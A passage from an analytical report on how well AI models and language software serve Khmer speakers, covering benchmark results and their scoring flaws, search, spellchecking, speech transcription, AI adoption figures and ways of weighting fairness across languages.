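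However, more data in the local language was not always better. Models wrote poor instructions in Luxembourgish, so Philippy and colleagues had them write instructions in English, French or German for tasks based on Luxembourgish texts. Prompt examples with instructions in one of these larger languages and answers in Luxembourgish also worked better than examples entirely in Luxembourgish. The researchers conclude that transfer and local data depend on each other. Transfer needs reliable text in the target language to work well, and there is usually too little of that text to train a good model without transfer.

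They suggest Luxembourgish may mark a practical upper limit on what transfer can achieve for low-resource languages. Khmer has no close relative in its own script, so it should gain less from similarities in spelling and vocabulary like those between Luxembourgish and German. Its distinctive script should at least keep most sentences in other languages out of its translation data, but a Khmer sentence can still be paired with the wrong English one.

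## How well the models of 2026 handle Khmer

In school mathematics, the best models of 2026 do almost as well in South-East Asia's low-resource languages as in English, while some small models score less than half as much as they do in English. It is harder to tell how well models handle Khmer itself, because few tests include it and fewer report its scores separately.

### Tests translated into Khmer

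The broadest test is DeepSEA, for which Han and colleagues at Google Research commissioned professional translations of existing tests. It covers 12 South-East Asian languages, each with 250 school mathematics problems, 735 multiple-choice science questions and 1,190 questions about short passages. It also tests how well models translate English texts into each language and summarize English articles in that language.

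Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino form the high-resource group, and Khmer is one of eight languages in the low-resource group. The first three score columns below give the English score, followed by the low-resource group's average. Mathematics and science scores are percentages of correct answers. Passage questions are scored from 0 to 100 by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The last column gives an automatic estimate of translation errors for the high-resource and low-resource groups, and lower is better.

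| Model | Mathematics | Science | Passage questions | Translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.5 / 86.1 | 87.9 / 81.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 98.8 / 95.4 | 84.9 / 82.6 | 87.1 / 80.3 | 2.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.4 / 92.8 | 85.3 / 83.3 | 73.8 / 65.8 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, open) | 96.0 / 83.6 | 79.2 / 71.5 | 85.5 / 73.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 |
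| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open) | 87.6 / 38.8 | 52.0 / 24.5 | 71.1 / 37.2 | 5.9 / 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba, open) | 93.2 / 36.2 | 68.2 / 49.2 | 71.9 / 37.9 | 8.2 / 17.6 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash loses 2.8 points in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 7B loses 57. Llama's 24.5% in science is about what guessing among four options would give. Both small models date from 2024, so newer models of the same size may do better. GPT-5.6 Luna scores low on passage questions even in English, because it often paraphrases when told to use the passage's exact words.

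The group averages are a poor guide to Khmer, since five of the eight languages use Latin letters. If the other seven languages had all matched Gemini 3.7 Flash's English score in mathematics, its Khmer score would be

8 × 96.4 − 7 × 99.2 = 76.8%.

Han and colleagues chart individual languages for only two models, and at least one of them did not have a drop that large. Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier version, scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in all 12 languages. It therefore scored less than 7 points lower in Khmer than in English in mathematics, and less than 3 points lower in science.

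Models do worse in Khmer on passage questions. Khmer, Burmese and Lao had the lowest scores in the test, all below 75. If Gemini 3 Flash also scored below 75 in these three languages, it must have averaged more than 82 in the five languages in Latin script, because its low-resource average was 79.5. Models can also do poorly in languages that use Latin script. Gemma 3 27B solved only 68.8% of the mathematics problems in Ilocano, far below its average for the group.

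### Answers that do not match the passage

The passage questions require a model to copy its answer from the text. Han and colleagues measured how often a model's answer appears there word for word. For four of the five models they compared, the rate fell steeply in Khmer and Burmese; the exception was Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were also lower in Thai and Lao than in the languages written in Latin script, particularly for open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

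Numerals cause some of these failures. Khmer has its own digits, so a passage may give a year as ១៩៩៣ where the model answers 1993. A reader would accept the answer, but a program that searches the passage for those exact characters would not find them. Han and colleagues classify every answer missing from the passage as a "contextual hallucination", which is too strong a term for a change of digits. They found such changes frequently but do not report what share of the failures came from them. Thai also has its own digits, but Thai writers often use Western ones, so numerals could still partly explain why Khmer does worse.

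A model could also fail the comparison if its output encodes a Khmer word's characters in a different order or leaves out a zero-width space. Normalizing both texts and converting all digits to one set before comparing them would remove these mismatches. Any remaining failures would be stronger evidence that the model had paraphrased the passage or invented an answer.

Mismatched digits and encodings also lower the passage-question scores, because those scores depend on how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Word boundaries may lower them further. If the scoring program splits text at spaces, one extra word in an unspaced Khmer answer reduces its score to zero, but the DeepSEA paper does not specify how its program divides Khmer. Most models also did better on passage questions when the prompt included three worked examples, which suggests that some of their mistakes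 were in the answer's format. Khmer's low scores are therefore only partly evidence of poor reading.

The mismatches still matter. For example, a program that highlights the sentence an answer came from has to find the quoted words in the document, so it would miss a year whose digits had changed.

### Questions written in Khmer

*Khmer PFGen-Bench*, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, has 50 questions that a native speaker wrote directly in Khmer. They cover 13 subjects informed by the Cambodian school curriculum. One question asks why the Tonle Sap lake changes size between the dry and rainy seasons, and another asks how heat differs from temperature. Each of 19 models answered every question ten times, in a sentence or two.

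No language model grades the answers. Instead, a program compares each one with a pool of reference answers that nine models wrote in advance. The pool has 18,274 answers, or about 365 for each question. The program first normalizes the encoding and digits, removes spaces and punctuation, and divides the text into character clusters. It then calculates three scores. For an answer of L clusters, where L is at most 134,

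F = (1/Z) × Σ s(g), adding up over every run g of one to ten clusters in the answer

T = (1/L) × Σ min(pᵢ / 0.02, 1), adding up over every cluster i

H = Π (1 − w_k), multiplying over every expected element k that the answer lacks.

s(g) is the share of reference answers to the question that contain the run g, and Z is a constant that gives the reference answers a score of 1. For each cluster, pᵢ is the highest s(g) among the three-cluster runs that include it. The weight w_k is 1 for an essential keyword and 0.5 for a less important one. The overall score is the average of F, T and H, and longer answers lose points.

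F stands for fluency and measures how typical the wording is. T stands for truthfulness, but it only measures how much of the answer consists of strings that also occur in at least 2% of the references, so it is not the rate of correct answers. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has a T of 0.88. One of the researchers checked 50 Khmer answers that the model had written as possible references and that had passed the automatic filters. Only 52% were correct, complete and properly spelled.

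H, for helpfulness, is much stricter. If a question has two keywords with weight 1 and one with weight 0.5, an answer missing only the less important one scores 0.5, while an answer missing either of the others scores zero. Of the benchmark's 216 keyword elements, 181 have a weight of 1.

The table shows 11 of the 19 models. A closed model is available only through its developer's service.

| Model | Type | F | T | H | Overall |
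|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.853 |
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.837 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.783 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.725 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.712 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.547 |
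| Gemma-SEA-LION v3 9B | regional, open | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.349 |
| Sailor2 8B | regional, open | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.348 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | regional, open | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.303 |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 8B | regional, open | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.280 |

Closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI took the seven highest places, with scores from 0.78 to 0.88. Grok 4.3, also a closed model, scored below all five of the large open models in the test. The four regional models, adapted to South-East Asian languages, came last. Their answers share many short strings with the references, as their F and T scores show, but almost never contain the essential facts.

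Size and age probably explain much of this. The regional models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from earlier generations. The researchers also ran them in a compressed form that can reduce quality. The test included no general-purpose model of the same size, so it doesn't show whether regional training helped or hurt. An earlier regional model, SeaLLM-13b, beat its contemporary ChatGPT-3.5 by a large margin in Khmer with GPT-4 as the judge, according to its developers' page, *SeaLLMs*.

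*Khmer PFGen-Bench* has no English version, so it ranks models in Khmer but doesn't compare their Khmer with their English. Gemini 4 Argon might score about the same or considerably higher on equivalent English questions.

### Local knowledge and regional scores

A model can process Khmer text well and still answer questions about Cambodia poorly. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests local knowledge in 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language from Wikipedia pages on topics little known elsewhere, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches an accepted one. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, and its best and worst languages were 35 points apart. Khmer, Farsi and Malay were among the hardest languages.

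To separate knowledge from reading ability, Hupkes and Bogoychev also asked the questions in English translation. The Bengali set rose from 26th easiest of 31 to 4th, and the Hindi set from 14th to 5th, so the models evidently had much of the knowledge needed but did less well in those languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev do not name Khmer among the languages that moved far. Its questions apparently remained among the hardest even in English, which suggests that poor reading of Khmer was not the main problem.

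This may be because the models knew little about Cambodia, or because the Khmer questions were harder. The researchers took pages from the 6,000 most visited in each language's Wikipedia. That is less than 0.1% of the English Wikipedia but nearly half of the Khmer one, even at its present size, so the Khmer questions may concern more obscure subjects. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute to simpler questions. Their results predate the models of 2026, which may know more about Cambodia.

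AI Singapore, a national research programme, runs a regional benchmark called SEA-HELM. The first version, described in *SEA-HELM* (2025), covered five languages, not including Khmer. The current release includes Khmer tasks, including reading comprehension, translation and conversation, according to *Khmer PFGen-Bench*. But the scores AI Singapore published in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (15 September 2026) cover seven other languages. Of these, Burmese is the closest match to Khmer, because it also has its own script, a similar amount of web text and the same resource class. The scores are scaled so that random guessing gets zero.

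| Model | Burmese | Thai | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B (NVIDIA) | 5.0 | 56.6 | 55.3 | 70.8 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B (adapted from Nemotron) | 31.4 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 73.1 |

Nemotron 3 Super is large and recent, yet it did little better than guessing in Burmese overall and scored zero in both general knowledge and cultural understanding. Regional training raised the Burmese score sixfold but left it far below the scores for the other languages. Khmer scores might be better or worse, but the Burmese results show that a model's strong performance in Indonesian or Vietnamese is no evidence that it handles Khmer well. Nemotron's tokenizer, which SEA-LION v4.8 keeps, is also inefficient for Khmer, producing about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer.

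### Why Khmer scores are less certain than English ones

A translated test can make a model look worse than it is. Reviewers checked samples of the DeepSEA translations and judged an average of 90.75% of the mathematics strings accurate across the languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash still solved 96.4% of the problems in the low-resource languages, so many of the flaws must have been harmless. But about one string in eleven was flawed, so translation mistakes could account for the whole 2.8-point gap between English and those languages. Han and colleagues acknowledge that translated wording may also favour models trained on a lot of translated text.

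Translated questions are more reliable for comparing models than for comparing languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared questions translated from English with questions written locally. Individual models' scores differed by up to 22 points in some languages, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that local questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese showed the differences between models more clearly than translated ones. DeepSEA is therefore better evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash outperforms Qwen2.5 7B in low-resource languages than it is of how far either model falls short of its English performance.

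Scores for open-ended answers are also uncertain because developers often have a language model grade them. Earlier research cited in *Khmer PFGen-Bench* found that this grading can be inconsistent or too generous in low-resource languages. No published study appears to measure how often the model's grades match those of Khmer speakers.

Even a sound judge can give a misleading score if it measures only part of the task. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) tested systems that search a set of Khmer documents and then answer from what they find. Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.859 for faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. However, the best search model placed a correct passage among its top three results for only 28.5% of the questions, and an answer based on the wrong passage can still score well for faithfulness.

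*Khmer PFGen-Bench* avoids automated judges, but it needs good reference answers, and models seldom write them in Khmer. The researchers estimated the share of attempts that produce a valid reference as

yield = share that passes the automatic filters × share of those that a person judges valid.

They did this for two open models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version with further training.

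| Model | Japanese | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, chat | 90% × 75% = 68% | 58% × 52% = 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 80% × 65% = 52% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| Qwen3 30B, chat | 75% × 50% = 38% | 22% × 8% = 2% |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 65% × 45% = 29% | 9% × 0% = 0% |

At a yield of 2%, a team would need about 2,000 attempts to get 40 valid answers to one question, plus a Khmer speaker to pick them out. These estimates are rough, because the researchers checked only 20 to 50 answers for each version and the Japanese and Khmer questions were different. Even so, every version did worse in Khmer, so a method that works in Japanese takes more work in Khmer and is more likely to let errors through. No one checked the main pool of 18,274 references individually. If several of the nine models made the same factual error, a tested model that repeated it could gain points.

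Including references that a model wrote itself also raised its score by up to 0.04, so the leaderboard leaves them out. But it keeps references from other models by the same developer, and replacing all of a family's references lowered the scores of the models that wrote them by about 0.03 to 0.05. The top five models are only 0.043 apart, so their order may depend partly on which models wrote the references.

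As a check on the benchmark, a native speaker rated 240 answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. When one answer came from a leading model and the other from a small regional one, the scoring program and the rater preferred the same answer in 97.4% of cases. When both came from leading models, the program and the rater agreed in only 59.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the leading models are far ahead of the small ones, but weak evidence of which leading model is best. The rater also wrote the questions, the reference answers and the keyword rules, and a check with only one rater can't show how often two Khmer speakers would disagree.

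### How far the gap has narrowed

DeepSEA tests several generations of Google's models on the same questions, so their losses can be compared. The table shows the difference in points between each model's English score and its average score in the low-resource group.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.8 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
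| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.1 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

The gap shrank with each new version of both the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini Flash models. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, it fell by nearly half in mathematics but only a quarter in questions about a passage. The two Gemma models have the same number of parameters, so size alone cannot explain the improvement.

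The gap in mathematics may be small partly because the test has become easy, and harder problems might reveal a wider one. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed only two of the 250 problems in English, so its English score has almost no room to rise. It missed an average of nine in the low-resource languages, though flawed translations may explain some of those errors.

Only leading closed models have been shown to perform nearly as well in Khmer as in English, and only on school mathematics and science. They also write far better Khmer answers than small regional models, though how that writing compares with their English has not been measured. Performance is weaker on reading a passage and quoting from it, but scoring problems make it unclear by how much. Large open models fall between the leading closed models and the small ones, and the small models tested so far are too inaccurate to rely on for factual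 answers in Khmer. None of these tests covers long Khmer documents or the day-long software tasks that leading models now complete from English instructions, so the gap between Khmer and English in such work is unknown.

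## What the gap costs users, and how to measure its unfairness

Test scores do not measure how the gap affects people who write, search and ask for advice in Khmer. The best evidence of lost usefulness comes from search. Many other effects are likely, given how the software works, but nobody has measured them among users.

### Writing and searching

In 2021 Buoy and colleagues noted that good Khmer spellcheckers were not common on the devices where people type. NextSpell offered some help, but Hong Raksmey reported in 2023 that its free version limited each user to 200 words and its paid version to 3,000. Users of the browser version had to copy their text onto its website, whereas English speakers usually see corrections in the program they are already writing in.

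False alarms are another problem for users. NextSpell and KhmerLang each flagged more than half of the common personal names in the 2025 tests, so many Cambodians could expect to see their own correctly spelled name marked as a mistake. Some users probably learn to ignore the marks, even on real errors, but no study appears to have checked this. Danh Hong told the newspaper that he began NextSpell after noticing more misspelled Khmer words, but his impression does not establish how large the increase was or whether poor tools caused it.

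The loss is easier to count in search. In Buoy and colleagues' search test, the word for "song" appeared in 239 articles. A search for the official spelling, ចម្រៀង, found 231 of them, while a search for ចំរៀង found 14. Many adults learned spellings like the second one at school, and most people wouldn't call it a mistake, but a reader who used it would have missed 94% of the articles.

The test used a search program that looked for exact matches, and commercial search engines may do better. But when Hosken collected Google's page counts for the encodings of "woman", they differed widely, which suggests that Google did not treat them all as one word then either. In the 2026 study of Khmer question answering, even the best search model usually failed to put a correct passage among its top results, though the study had no English version for comparison.

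New words cause another kind of failure. Some search programs find articles that use related words by means of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Buoy and colleagues looked up the Khmer word for Covid in an existing set of embeddings made from Khmer Wikipedia and got no results. Their own set, made from about 30 million words of Wikipedia and news, linked the word to "virus" and "corona". During the pandemic, a search for "Covid" that relied on the older set could not have found an article that said only "coronavirus". It is not known whether any Cambodian missed health advice for this reason.

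Buoy and colleagues warn that identical-looking words also create a security risk, because they make spoofing possible. For example, a fraudster could open an account whose name looks exactly like a bank's but consists of different codes. The researchers do not report any actual frauds.

### Voice messages instead of typing

Half of Facebook Messenger's voice traffic worldwide came from Cambodia, according to Rest of World's *Fifty percent of Facebook Messenger’s total voice traffic comes from Cambodia* (2021), which draws on internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Cambodia had 16.8 million people in 2022, by the OECD's count, or about 0.2% of the world's population. Facebook's employees did not know why its share was so high. One suggested a survey, and some wondered whether low literacy was the cause. In 2020 the company tried to question users in countries where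 people sent a lot of audio, but it found only one Cambodian respondent.

Rest of World attributes the habit mainly to the complexity of Khmer and to users adapting to technology that was not designed for them. This is plausible, because a phone keyboard cannot show all the Khmer characters at once, and the typist has to enter subscripts and vowels in an order that isn't visible on the screen. The number of keystrokes is probably not the main obstacle, since the word for "woman", ស្ត្រី, takes six code points and the English word has five letters.

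But the share of traffic does not establish the cause. Literacy could contribute, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several much larger countries have lower literacy rates and produced less voice traffic. Habit could matter too, because people tend to answer a voice message with another one. A survey of Cambodian users could separate these explanations, as could a comparison of how often the same people type and record before and after they get a better keyboard. The figure also does not mean that Cambodians send half of their own messages by voice, and there appears to be no newer figure to show whether the pattern has lasted.

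Voice messages let people communicate without typing, but they are hard to search or skim. People also still need text to fill in a form or write to an office. Automatic transcription could help with both problems if it worked well enough.

### How well software transcribes Khmer

Research on Khmer speech goes back many years. In *First Broadcast News Transcription System for Khmer Language*, Seng, Sam and colleagues built a system that based its model of speech on written letters. Several free models now exist. The developer of one, *whisper base khmer*, reports a character error rate of about 22.8% on FLEURS, a standard test of formal sentences read aloud, and about 19% on speech like that in its training data.

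If errors were independent, a model with a 22.8% character error rate would get only about 27% of five-character words fully right (0.772⁵). Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but a user would still have to correct much of the text. Commercial transcription in well-resourced languages typically gets 5% to 15% of words wrong, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). The best system for Bambara, a West African language, got 47.5% wrong. These are word error rates, which usually exceed character error rates for the same transcript because one wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. The free Khmer model is therefore much less accurate than what English speakers can expect.

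It is also a small model, and larger commercial ones may do much better. Hongleng's *KASEKOR ASR v0.0* describes another free model as a student's early research version, not a finished transcription service. There is evidently demand for such a service. Kiripost's *Making AI Listen to Khmer* profiles a start-up by five young Cambodian developers that offers transcription, summaries and captions.

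Accuracy also depends on who is speaking and where. *whisper base khmer* works best on clear, careful speech and is weaker on casual speech recorded by phone in a noisy room, and on numbers, names and English words. Someone who sends voice messages from a market stall would probably get worse transcripts than a newsreader, who needs them less. No published test appears to compare accuracy for men and women, for old and young speakers, or for different parts of Cambodia. Digital Divide Data's *Khmer ASR Cultural Dataset* (2026) includes each speaker's gender, age group and home city, so researchers could start to make such comparisons. But its enlarged version has only eight speakers, too few to distinguish group differences from individual ones.

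### Moderation and wrong answers

There is little evidence on how well companies moderate Khmer posts. Rest of World's *The Facebook Papers reveal staggering failures in the Global South* (2021) reviewed more than 60 news reports based on Haugen's documents and concluded that Facebook had long underinvested in countries outside the West, leaving users exposed to hate speech, disinformation and violent content. That conclusion covers many countries and does not include an error rate for Khmer.

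Moderation programs may miss abuse in Khmer because some words can be encoded in more than one way. If an insult has 12 encodings, like the word for "woman", and a program's blocklist contains only one, the program will miss the other 11 unless it normalizes the text. A modern language model might recognise the insult anyway. A company could check for missed abuse by having Khmer speakers label a sample of posts, then comparing the labels with what its program removed and what it left up.

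Safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, may also work less well in low-resource languages. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the safety and quality of answers varied significantly across 74 languages.

There appears to be no published study of people harmed by wrong chatbot answers in Khmer about health, schooling or government. Many people in poorer countries would encounter such answers in schoolwork. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schooling was the most common main use in two-thirds of countries, and its share tended to be larger where incomes were lower (the rank correlation with income was −0.64). Even the best model on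 *Khmer PFGen-Bench* left out some expected facts when answering school questions, so Cambodian pupils are likely to receive some incomplete answers. Nobody seems to have studied in classrooms how often pupils notice these omissions or whether the omissions affect what they learn.

### Who uses AI, and in which language

Few Cambodians use AI tools. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 4.6% of them used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 5.1% in the second half. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that this share grew by 24.8% from the first half of 2025 to early 2026, which implies that it reached about 5.7%. Worldwide, the share in early 2026 was 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64. Cambodia's share grew faster in relative terms, but it rose by only about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 worldwide.

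*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates these figures from data that Microsoft's products collect, adjusted for access to devices and for use on phones. The adjustment matters more, and adds more uncertainty, in a country where most people go online by phone.

Microsoft names better support for local languages as a main reason for recent growth in use in Asia. Its evidence includes a test in 14 languages, of which only Indonesian is from South-East Asia. It also points to Japan, where use rose quickly as models improved at Japanese. The link is weaker for Cambodia, where use grew by almost exactly the same proportion as in Vietnam (24.9%), although Vietnamese has about 76 times as much web text as Khmer. Models may have improved in both languages, or the growth may have come from something else the two countries share, such as the spread of smartphones.

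*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on the effect of language by comparing 147 countries and territories. It groups them by the resources of their dominant language, with Cambodia in the low-resource group. In 2025, 9.9% of people in that group used AI, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this difference reflects wealth and infrastructure. After allowing for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, the paper estimates that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points, or 21% of the group's actual level (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%).

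The estimate is fairly uncertain. Four statistical methods gave similar results, from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the intervals for two of them just included zero. The researchers did not adjust for schooling or literacy, which could account for some of the effect. They also assigned each country only one language, which may hide part of the effect by placing some countries in the wrong group. Benin, for example, counts as a high-resource country, presumably because its official language is French, although many people there speak Fon. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates.

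If the average estimate held for Cambodia, removing the language disadvantage would raise use by about 1.2 points, a tenth of the difference between Cambodia and the world average. Better Khmer models alone would therefore leave most of that difference in place.

Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of a chatbot's users in each country who mostly wrote in English with the share of the population who know English. English was more common among users than in the population in Asia, Oceania and Africa, but less common in Europe and the Americas.

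Model quality may be part of the reason. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's usage with the average score of 15 models on an exam in that language. Languages other than English that scored below about 65 were mostly used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, usage tended to rise with the score. The Asian and Oceanian languages they examined averaged 58.1 and the African ones 41.3. But languages with high scores also tend to have wealthier speakers, so the pattern does not prove that quality drives the choice of language. The data also predate the large improvements of 2025 and 2026.

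### Measuring how well technology serves the world

To say whether the gap is unfair, and which improvements would do most to reduce the unfairness, one has to decide how much each language should count. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make that decision explicit. They first define the utility of a technology in language l as

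u_l = performance in l / best possible performance.

If the best possible performance is unknown, they divide by the performance in the best-served language. They then give each language a weight based on its number of speakers n_l:

d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_k^τ, adding up over all languages k.

The exponent τ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, a language with ten times as many speakers has ten times the weight, so every speaker counts equally. At 0, every language counts equally, however many people speak it. The overall score is the weighted average

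M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l, adding up over all languages l,

which is 1 if the technology works perfectly in every language and 0 if nobody benefits.

Suppose the world has only two languages, Khmer with 19 million native speakers and English with about 400 million, based on Misra and colleagues' figure of 5.1% of the world's population. Language technology has a utility of 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Khmer. A developer can fund only one project, which would raise the utility either to 0.92 in English or to 0.8 in Khmer.

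| τ | Weight of English | Weight of Khmer | M before | Gain from the English project | Gain from the Khmer project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.882 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0.828 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.700 | 0.010 | 0.150 |

With every speaker counting equally, the present situation scores 0.88 and the English project is the better choice. With every language counting equally, the same situation scores only 0.70 and the Khmer project does 15 times as much good. The two projects are equally valuable when

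τ = log(Khmer improvement / English improvement) / log(English speakers / Khmer speakers) = log 15 / log 21 ≈ 0.89.

Below that value, the Khmer project scores higher. In this example, the small improvement in English is preferable only if languages are weighted almost strictly by number of speakers. If the English project raised utility by 0.01 instead, the Khmer project would score higher at every value of τ.

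As τ falls, Khmer's weight always rises relative to English's, but when all 6,500 or so languages are included, it falls relative to that of thousands of smaller languages. The average language has a little over a million speakers, so Khmer is one of the larger ones, and its weight drops from about 0.23% when every speaker counts equally to 0.015% when every language does. Blasi and colleagues' rankings change in the same way. Counting by speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish among the priorities, even though current technology serves them fairly well. An intermediate weighting favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba, which have many speakers and weak technology. A weighting closer to equality between languages favours those with small communities of speakers, such as Warlpiri in Australia.

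The measure has limits, some of which its designers point out. A given score may benefit some users more than others, and usefulness may not rise evenly with performance. For instance, a small gain in accuracy might make a spellchecker worth using. The calculation also treats a language as if all its speakers used one standard version. When Blasi and colleagues examined question answering in Swahili, they found utility about 10% lower for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. The data come from published research, so a good commercial product may not count if nobody has published a test of it.

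More fundamentally, M measures how much of the demand technology meets on average, so it can rise while the gap between languages grows. In the two-language example with τ at 1, the English project raises M but widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.42. Judging equality therefore requires looking at the utility of each language as well as M.

### Equal quality or investment by number of speakers

The case for equal quality begins with the fact that nobody chooses a first language. A Cambodian and an Australian may need the same advice about a fever or the same help with a job application. If the Cambodian gets a worse answer, and the service costs more to run because of how tokenizers divide Khmer, neither effort nor need explains the difference. The argument is strongest for services people can't easily do without. For example, a ministry that moves its forms online takes on a duty to make them work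 in the national language.

Requiring strictly equal quality in every language is unrealistic, because no budget would bring thousands of languages to the level of English soon. A company could also meet the requirement by making its English product worse, which would help nobody. A minimum standard avoids both problems. For example, a health chatbot could be required to reach a certain accuracy in every language in which a company offers it. Companies might respond by withdrawing the chatbot in languages where it falls short, however, so the standard would also have to specify which languages they must cover.

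Some people argue for investing in languages by number of speakers, because money and skilled people are scarce and each hour of work should go where it helps the most people. Khmer would probably receive more under this principle than it does now. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. Researchers also have little career incentive to change this, since papers that covered more languages did not attract more citations. Icelandic has more web text than Khmer despite having far fewer speakers, which is a rough sign that Khmer is under-served even by a standard that seems to favour large languages.

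Within Cambodia, the same principle would work against speakers of Tampuan, Brao and Kuay, who also write in the Khmer script but whose communities are each tiny compared with the Khmer-speaking majority. If only numbers mattered, a Cambodian language programme would spend almost nothing on their languages. People who argue that Khmer deserves support alongside English because languages have equal worth would have to accept the same argument from these groups.

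### Whether users can switch to English

One reply to both arguments is that people who speak English as well as Khmer can simply use the English version. Some clearly do, as the Copilot data suggest for Asia as a whole. Let b be the share of Khmer speakers who can switch, and e the fraction of the English version's utility that they get in their second language. The average utility for Khmer speakers is then

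(1 − b) × u_K + b × max(u_K, e × u_E),

where u_K and u_E are the utilities of the Khmer and English versions. Keep the utilities at 0.5 and 0.9, and assume that b is 20% and e is 0.8. The bilingual fifth switch and get 0.72, which raises the average from 0.50 to 0.54. The other four-fifths still get 0.5.

Switching somewhat reduces the benefit of improving the Khmer version. If that version rose to 0.8, the average gain would be 0.26, not 0.30, because bilingual users were already doing better than the Khmer version allowed. A larger bilingual share would make the reduction greater. Misra and colleagues note that reliable figures on second-language speakers are often missing, so the right value of b for Cambodia is uncertain.

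The Copilot data may also make switching look more common than it is. English could be overrepresented because bilingual people choose it, or because people who know only the local language tried the chatbot and stopped using it when it worked poorly. Daepp and Slaughter counted only people with at least five conversations, which would have excluded anyone who gave up sooner. They also warn against treating the problem as a lack of skill among users, because that shifts the work of fixing it from developers to users, who would have to learn English.

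People who cannot switch to English are likely to have less schooling, be older or live outside the cities, though the studies here do not measure this for Cambodia. Adults who cannot read are worse off still, because they cannot use text in either language. They need software that understands spoken Khmer.

Even people fluent in both Khmer and English cannot do everything in English. An English spellchecker will not find the mistakes in a Khmer letter, and an English query will not match the text of a Khmer court notice unless the search engine can translate between the two languages. A parent who uses English at work may still want to help a child with Khmer homework.

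## Ways of closing the gap and what each achieves

People who want better Khmer software have four main options. They can build tools for single tasks, train an existing general model further on South-East Asian text, use the best foreign models as they are, or produce more Khmer data.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task Khmer tools | labelled data for each task, modest computing power | a spellchecker, translator or document reader, often able to run offline | the local developer |
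| Regional models | an open model, billions of tokens of regional text, thousands of hours of chip time | a general model that anyone can download | whoever runs a copy, within the licence |
| Frontier models | a fee per token and an internet connection | the best general performance in Khmer | a company abroad |
| New data | speakers' time and permission to publish | text, recordings and word lists | whoever sets the licence |

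### Tools for a single task

A small model can be good at one task. Kaing and colleagues also trained a version of PrahokBART with only 62 million parameters, a tenth as many as mBART50, that needs an eighth of the computation per token. It scored 25.4 in summarization, against 19.7 for mBART50, and the two scored almost the same in translation. Stored at one byte per parameter, it would take up about 62 MB, small enough for almost any phone. However, the team had to train it separately for each task, with examples of that task.

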